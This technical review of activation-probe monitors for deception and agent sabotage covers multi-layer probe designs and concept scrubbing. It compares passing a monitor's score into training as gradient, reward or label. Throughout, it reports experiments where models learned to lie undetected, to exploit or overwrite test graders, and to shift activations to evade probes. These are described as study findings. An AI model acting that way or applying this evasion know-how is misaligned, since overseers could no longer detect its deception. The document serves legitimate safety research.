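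When Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defence as a whole in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, its accuracy on altered images fell from 62% to 11% on one dataset and from 48% to 14% on another. The defence also used noisy copies of each image at several resolutions, so the layers weren't the only part that failed. Still, tests that target one layer at a time can make a multi-layer monitor look much safer than it is.

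### Ways to combine layers

The simplest design is a linear probe on the concatenated activations of several layers, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Because it still has only one direction, a low score at one layer can cancel a high score at another. Take the example with the absolute value, and add the score of a probe on the first coordinate after layer 1 to that of a probe on the second coordinate after layer 2:

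| Deceptive texts | Probe at layer 1 | Probe at layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before training | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First half, after training | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second half, after training | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The sum of the two scores misses half of the deceptive texts, while the any-fires rule, which flags a text when either probe fires, catches all of them. Refitting the joined probe would help, because it could put all its weight on layer 2. The choice hardly matters in the example with the persistent shift, where the sum reaches zero after a shift of 4.5, compared with 5 for the any-fires rule.

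The any-fires rule raises the false alarm rate. Six probes that each flag 1% of benign texts could together flag up to 6%, and raising their thresholds to compensate lowers recall. Averaging the probes' probabilities is a compromise. A probe's probability can't go below zero however far training lowers its raw score, so one probe can lower the average of six by at most 1/6.

More elaborate designs learn how layers and tokens interact. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduced an axial probe, a small four-block transformer that processes activations from six layers and many tokens. In each block, attention first combines information from earlier tokens at the same layer, then from different layers at the same token. The score comes from the last token.

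They also adapted an early-fusion covariance probe from Goodfire. It joins the six layers' activations at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and uses the mean of each number across tokens and how the numbers vary together. It could therefore distinguish a reply in which one of these numbers alternates between 2 and −2 from a reply in which it stays at 0, although the mean is 0 in both.

### Detecting sabotage by AI agents

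Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, compared these designs with simpler ones in October 2026. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on AI agents that used tools to complete a task, some of which were also told to carry out a hidden side task.

After each step, the researchers appended a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They scored the probe once with "No" filled in as the answer and once with "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores. A good monitor should flag every step from the start of the side task onwards.

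The linear baseline already read several layers. It averaged the probabilities of six linear probes, one at each layer that the axial and covariance probes used. Another baseline replaced each linear probe with a small non-linear network. Both baselines took activations from a single token. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate in 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage by agents.

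| Agent | Six linear probes | Six small networks | Axial probe | Covariance probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 29.1% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 9.0% | 3.2% |

On Kimi K3, the axial and covariance probes had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear probes. Their advantage was larger on a second benchmark, BashArena, where they scored 0.97 to 0.99 and both baselines scored between 0.73 and 0.85. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, however, the linear probes caught about 50% more sabotage steps than either of the more complex designs.

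The axial probe for Nemotron-3 Ultra learned the training task better than the linear probes did, so poor fitting doesn't explain the reversal on sabotage. On held-out transcripts from the training dataset, its AUROC was 0.999, while the linear probes averaged 0.969. It has about 8 million parameters, compared with roughly 50,000 for the six linear probes together, so it may have relied more on features specific to the training transcripts.

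These results can't show whether reading several layers helps, since every design used the same six layers. The designs differ in size, in how many tokens they use and in whether information from different layers can interact. The monitored models also stayed frozen, so Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test how an axial probe responds to training pressure. It might resist better because it can detect inconsistencies between layers, or worse because a complicated non-linear score may change a lot after a small shift.

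### The cost of hiding a concept at every layer

Hiding a concept from linear probes at many layers requires equalising the class means at each of those layers. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues did this with a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They computed the erasing edit for the input to the first layer, applied it, ran the edited activations through that layer, then computed the next edit from the result. Computing all the edits on the original model could leave the concept partly intact, because each edit changes the activations at every later layer.

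In one experiment, researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, using the number of bits needed to encode each byte (lower is better). As a control, they erased random subspaces with the same number of dimensions at every layer.

| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | Part of speech scrubbed | Guessing from token frequency |
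|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Random erasure did almost no damage, but scrubbing part of speech more than doubled the bits needed and left both Pythia models in the table worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at a single layer of BERT, word prediction changed only slightly if that layer came before layer 8. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast fits the argument from depth that a model can tolerate losing a concept at one layer if later layers can recover it.

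A model trained against a monitor might be damaged much less than the scrubbed models were. Its weights can change, so later layers could learn to use a non-linear version of the concept, whereas the scrubbed models had to keep using weights trained with a linear one. The damage also depends on the edit. An alternative erasure method raised the figure for LLaMA 7B to 3.24, and training might produce an edit that does less damage than LEACE, which minimises the change to activations at each layer rather than the final loss of accuracy.

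Part of speech is an unusually demanding test because it matters for predicting almost every word. Deception matters in far fewer places, and Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on narrower concepts. Training would also need to hide the concept only at the layers the monitor reads. If the monitor read six of a model's sixty layers, the concept could be linearly readable at the other fifty-four, although the model would need to hide and recover it repeatedly.

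### The missing comparison

*Neural Chameleons* (2025), which studied trained evasion, found that single-layer linear monitors were the most vulnerable and that multi-layer ensembles were more resilient but not secure. However, adding layers usually means adding probes, so the extra resilience could come from either. The honesty training by the ETH Zurich and Tübingen group doesn't settle this, because it used sixteen layers both with one probe per layer and with sixteen probes per layer.

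No published experiment appears to hold the number of probes fixed and vary only whether they share a layer. A developer could test this by fitting six probes at one layer, six at neighbouring layers and six at widely spaced layers, then training a copy of the model against each set. The examples, tokens, rule for combining scores and total penalty would be the same for all three. If only the widely spaced set did better than the single-layer set, the benefit would come from changes in the concept's direction with depth, and monitoring more layers would not be enough by itself.

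## How a monitor's score reaches the model during training

A developer can use the score from a single-direction or subspace monitor to change a model's weights in several ways. The developer can pass the gradient through the probe, as in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments, use the score as a reward for each answer the model writes, or use it to label pairs of answers before training begins. These methods give the training process very different amounts of information about the monitor, and a linear probe that fails with one method can succeed with another.

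### Gradients, rewards and labels

Fel and colleagues separate the two ways in which training can lower a monitor's average score. If the model writes an answer y with probability p(y) and the monitor gives it a score s(y), then

gradient of the average score = average of [s(y) × gradient of log p(y)] + average of [gradient of s(y)]

The first term makes high-scoring answers less likely. The second shifts the activations so that an answer with the same wording gets a lower score. Using the score as a reward applies only the first term, while passing the gradient through the probe includes the second.

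For a linear probe with score w · h + b, the gradient with respect to the activation h is w, so a single update gives training the probe's whole direction. A reward provides only one number per answer or per token, so what lowers the score can be found only by comparing answers. A preference label provides even less information, because it indicates which of two existing answers to favour but not how the monitor would score an answer outside the dataset.

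Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes the direct incentive to lower every score by the same amount. Suppose the model writes four answers with monitor scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1. Relative to their average of 1, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so training makes the first answer less likely and the last more likely. Lowering all four scores by 4 would leave these differences unchanged, so the reward doesn't favour this shift. Training with gradients through the probe would favour it, because it lowers the average score. A common shift of this kind helped models evade frozen probes in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments. A reward can still shift activations as a side effect, because the same weights determine both the activations and the next word.

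### Reading the trained model or a fixed copy

The monitor can read the activations of the model being trained or those of a fixed copy of the original model. With a fixed copy, the developer feeds each answer through the copy and runs the probe there. A given text then always gets the same score, so changing the trained model's activations can lower the score only if it changes what the model writes.

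| Route | What training can find out | Can shifting the trained model's activations lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the probe | The direction that lowers the score fastest at each token | Yes, and training pushes for it directly |
| Reward, probe on the trained model | Which of the sampled answers score lower | Yes, as a side effect |
| Reward, probe on a fixed copy | Which of the sampled answers score lower | No |
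| Labels fixed beforehand | Which answer in each existing pair to favour | No |

Scoring with a fixed copy of the model turns an activation monitor into a text classifier. If one model writes a sentence it represents as true and another writes the same sentence but represents it as false, both get the same score. This is a serious drawback for detecting deception that leaves no sign in the output.

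Fel and colleagues also ran the harmfulness experiment with a difference-of-means direction on a fixed copy of the model, using its score as a reward. At the same level of general ability, the resulting models were less harmful than models trained against continuously updated probes, and their harmfulness remained easier to monitor. The two methods differ both in how the score reaches the model and in which model the probe reads, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

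In an early experiment, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a linear probe on a reward model's activations and subtracted a multiple of the probe's sycophancy score from the reward. A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they kept the comment with the highest adjusted reward. Choosing from more comments made the selected ones more sycophantic under the ordinary reward and less sycophantic under the adjusted one. Because the language model was not trained, the experiment could show that the probe recognised sycophancy in existing comments, but not how well it would do so after a model was trained against it.

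### One probe, with honest and deceptive results

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, changed the model's weights. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the log.

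Their detector was a single logistic-regression probe at the middle layer of the original model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. To imitate human raters who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it, they valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. These values determined how often each answer won its pair.

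They then used the labels in two ways. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), they trained the language model directly on the labelled pairs. With reinforcement learning, they fitted a reward model to the labels, let the language model write its own answers, and reinforced those the reward model scored highly. The detector affected training only through the labels in both methods, but with reinforcement learning the language model could try new answers.

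| Training method | Share of lies that the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, deception rose above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. Models trained with DPO lied roughly as often as the labels favoured lies. At a detection rate of 82%, the labels would favour the lie in about a fifth of the pairs, and the trained model lied 15% of the time.

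The threshold for reinforcement learning is higher than the reward values alone would suggest. If the detector catches a share T of lies at random, a lie has an average value of

−1 × T + 2 × (1 − T) = 2 − 3T

This exceeds the value of telling the truth only when T is below one third. Yet models became deceptive even when the detector caught more than two thirds of lies, probably because its mistakes were not random. Through reinforcement learning, the models could learn to tell almost only the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

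Penalizing drift from an honest starting model also made a large difference. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty led to roughly 90% undetected lies, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. When the detector caught 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave raised the detection rate from 68% to 91% just by lowering the detector's threshold, which increased the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%.

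The same type of one-direction detector therefore produced mostly honest or mostly deceptive models, depending on its threshold and the drift penalty. These choices can matter as much as the number of directions, although Cundy and Gleave didn't test a monitor with several directions. Extra directions would help if they caught lies that the first one missed. The drift penalty protects honesty only if the starting model is honest.

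The detector ran on a fixed copy, not on the model being trained, so the models that evaded it did so entirely through their wording. Many of the deceptive answers still scored well above typical honest ones, just below the threshold used in training, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes on a fixed copy of Gemma-3-12B to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained the model to write long factual answers and to correct them. Two probes located claims and estimated whether each was false. When the probes flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes read the fixed copy's activations and rewarded good retractions and corrections.

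The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction did not come from a change in the model's unaided answers:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections in the text made later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolved false claims | 13 |

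The total also depended on writing 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose among them. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not improve simply by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using a large language model with web search.

The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model instead of the original, the probes selected equally successful corrections, though this comparison used a single training run. The probes for finding false claims also remained useful. In one setting, 85% of their flags were correct, and they caught 56% of false claims.

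This is encouraging evidence for using probes in training, but it is a mild test of training against a monitor. The probes that detected hallucinations were not part of the reward, so the model gained no reward by hiding false claims from them. The reward probes detected good corrections, which the model had to write out in full. Prasad and colleagues think the fixed copy made the desired behaviour easier to learn than evasion, but accept that longer training could change this.

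### Testing gradients against rewards

The closest comparison of the two routes is in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (November 2026), where Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems whose automatic grader had loopholes. Without a monitor, the model increasingly used the loopholes instead of solving the problems.

They prepared the monitors beforehand, using the original model's activations on examples that another model had written, and kept the monitors frozen during training. One monitor was a linear probe, one used a difference of means, and two were versions of a non-linear monitor that condenses the activations at all tokens so far into a short vector. Each condition ran for 720 steps with three random seeds.

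| Monitor | Score used as a reward | Gradient passed through the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs | Failed in all three |
| Non-linear monitor | Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs | Failed in all three |
| Non-linear monitor with a linear output | Not tested | Failed in one of three |
| Difference of means | Stopped early when the reward collapsed | Failed in all three |

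They then had the final models read 278 earlier answers that used the loopholes. After training with gradients, no monitor flagged any of them at its original threshold, even in the two runs where cheating had stayed low. After training with rewards, the linear probe and the non-linear monitor still flagged nearly all of them.

Whether the score reached the model through the reward or the gradient therefore mattered more in this experiment than the shape of the monitor. But the runs also differed in how they treated cheating. In the reward runs, a heavily flagged answer lost its reward for passing the tests. The gradient runs kept that reward and added a separate penalty, so cheating was still rewarded once the activations had changed. The activations may not have changed much in every respect, because one non-linear monitor still had an AUROC above 0.99 on individual tokens after gradient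 training.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests, and used the reward to penalise answers that a probe flagged. They had fitted the probe on related data from elsewhere, and ran it on the activations of the model being trained. Most runs still ended with the model cheating. At first, the model wrote cheating answers that the probe would have missed even when run on the original model. Later, the activations changed too, so that the same text scored lower in the trained model than in the original.

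A reward can therefore shift activations even though no gradient passes through the probe. Some of this shift may be an ordinary effect of training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning reduced a probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar data to 0.376 across four models, although the training never involved a probe. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, larger monitor penalties were associated with larger shifts, but the correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation.

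Probe quality probably explains much of the difference from Ustaomeroglu and Qu, whose examples showed the same kinds of cheating that the model later adopted. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe on cheating answers from three earlier training runs, it suppressed the cheating. The probe caused no shift in activations when they repeated those three runs, but it caused a clear shift in seven runs with new seeds. A monitor that suppresses cheating therefore may not stay accurate.

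They also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, to test whether patterned mistakes make a monitor easier to evade. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the average reward was about 0.8 for cheating and 1.25 for an honest attempt. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This supports the explanation for the high threshold in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

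Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, completely avoided the shift in activations, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed.

### Whether to train against monitors at all

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". Mowshowitz holds that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or on the tools for examining that process. People use those tools to detect misbehavior, and training on them would teach the model to defeat them just when people most need them.

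The gradient results of Ustaomeroglu and Qu fit this warning, since the monitors stopped flagging known cheating. But new linear probes still worked in most of the experiments by Fel and colleagues, and the original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. The warning is stronger for hidden deception, because fitting a new detector requires labelled examples, and a developer who believes the deception is gone has little reason to look for them.

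*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* calls training on a misalignment detector "doomed" but recommends using one to check finished models. Suppose half of training runs produce an aligned model, 40% a misaligned model that the detector catches, and 10% a misaligned model that it misses. If the developer discards every model the detector flags and starts again, the chance that the accepted model is aligned rises from 50% to 50/60, or 83%. Training on the detector could instead turn models it would have caught into models it misses.

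That argument applies best when runs are cheap enough to repeat. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and that some are better used in training while others should be held out. The measures a developer holds out are the ones it can still use to evaluate the model afterwards.

Another objection compares training to natural selection. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that repeated training creates new bad behaviours, the monitor removes those it detects, and the undetected ones accumulate. It therefore proposes evaluating the version of the model from before such training, and trusting the new model no more than that version. Cundy and Gleave's reinforcement learning results show this kind of selection. But evaluating the earlier version can miss behaviour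 that training produces later, as it would have in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, where the original model hardly cheated at all.

Neel Nanda argues against a blanket rule because every training objective is an imperfect proxy and gradient descent generally takes the easiest path. The monitor has to be extremely robust if evading it is the only way for the model to do well, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, evasion only has to be harder than learning the intended behaviour. Goodfire has a similar principle of not fighting gradient descent. Nanda also questions how much there is to lose by training against a monitor, because no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to serve as the final check.

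Good evidence supports the condition about ease. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their programming problems with easier ones, which raised the share the original model solved from 20% to 49%. With no monitor to evade, the share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. Cundy and Gleave instead made evasion harder, using a better detector or a stronger drift penalty.

But the condition is hard to apply in advance. Cundy and Gleave had to train many models to find the point at which the models became deceptive, and the change was abrupt. A developer whose detector catches 80% of known lies can't easily tell how many it will catch among the new lies that emerge during training.

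*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a more specific reason to use a probe's score as a reward rather than backpropagate through the probe. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the model already shows. If the probe is accurate, most unflagged answers are unflagged because the model behaved well, so training mainly reinforces good behaviour. When gradients pass through the probe, it is easier to move a representation slightly than to change the complicated behaviour behind it.

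This argument depends on how common the bad behaviour is. The table assumes a probe that misses 10% of cheating answers and never flags honest ones:

| Answers that cheat | Unflagged answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 95% | 66% |

When the model cheats on nearly every answer, most of the answers the probe doesn't flag are cheats it missed, so training reinforces evading the probe. Using the probe's score in the reward is therefore safest when the developer starts before cheating becomes common.

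Steven Byrnes accepts the warning for ordinary language models, but in February 2026 he conditionally defended using interpretability in the training loop. He argues that people already have something like it, because believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad even when they can't see any sign of it. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The belief that a friend is suffering affects the reward, and the reward changes desires but doesn't directly rewrite the beliefs that produced it. Training therefore has no direct gradient for corrupting what the interpretability system reads.

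Language models have no such separation, but a fixed copy imitates part of it, since training never changes the network that the monitor reads. Separation removes one way of evading a monitor but doesn't correct the monitor's mistakes. Byrnes added that a plan that happens to avoid the alarm could still earn reward and become more common, which Cundy and Gleave had already seen happen with their fixed detector.

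### What a held-out monitor can show

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training to check for evasion. If this monitor raises an alarm when the training monitor doesn't, that is useful evidence of evasion, provided it isn't a false alarm. If neither raises an alarm, the result is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may have changed or both monitors may have failed.

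Suppose these two possibilities are equally likely before the check, and the held-out monitor never gives false alarms. How much its silence tells the developer depends on how often it would catch a model that had evaded the training monitor:

| Chance of catching an evasive model | Chance of evasion if the held-out monitor is silent |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

A monitor with a 10% chance of catching evasion hardly changes the initial estimate of 50%, however accurate it was on the original model.

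A held-out probe is less likely to still catch deception if its direction is similar to that of the probe used in training. Suppose both probes have weight vectors of length 1 and flag scores above 0, and a deceptive activation scores 2 on each. Training that lowers the first score to −1 by the shortest route moves the activation by 3. If the cosine between the probes is 0.9, the held-out probe's score falls by 2.7, to −0.7, and it stops flagging the activation. If the cosine is 0.25, the score falls by only 0.75 and the probe still flags it. The developer should also check how strongly the two scores correlate on the trained model's activations, since the angle between the weights can be misleading.

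Held-out monitors that read text can also share the training monitor's weaknesses. After Wong and colleagues trained against one language-model judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30 to 34%. These figures come from three runs and have wide error bars, but using a different model as the judge clearly didn't make the check independent.

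The choice of check depends on which kind of evasion the developer suspects. Running the same probe on the original and trained models, with identical text, shows whether the activations have shifted. This comparison can't detect wording that fools the probe in both models, so the developer needs a behavioural test for that, such as comparing an answer with the facts the model received.

If the training monitor reads only a fixed copy of the model, the trained model's own activations can also provide a check, because the reward never depended on them. A probe on these activations might detect a lie whose wording gets a low score in the copy. It should use different directions from the training probe, since wording that lowers the score in the copy may also lower it in the trained model while the two are still similar.

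A held-out monitor also becomes less independent each time the developer acts on its score. If the developer changes the data or the penalty until the monitor stops firing, the score influences training, although much more slowly than it would through a gradient.
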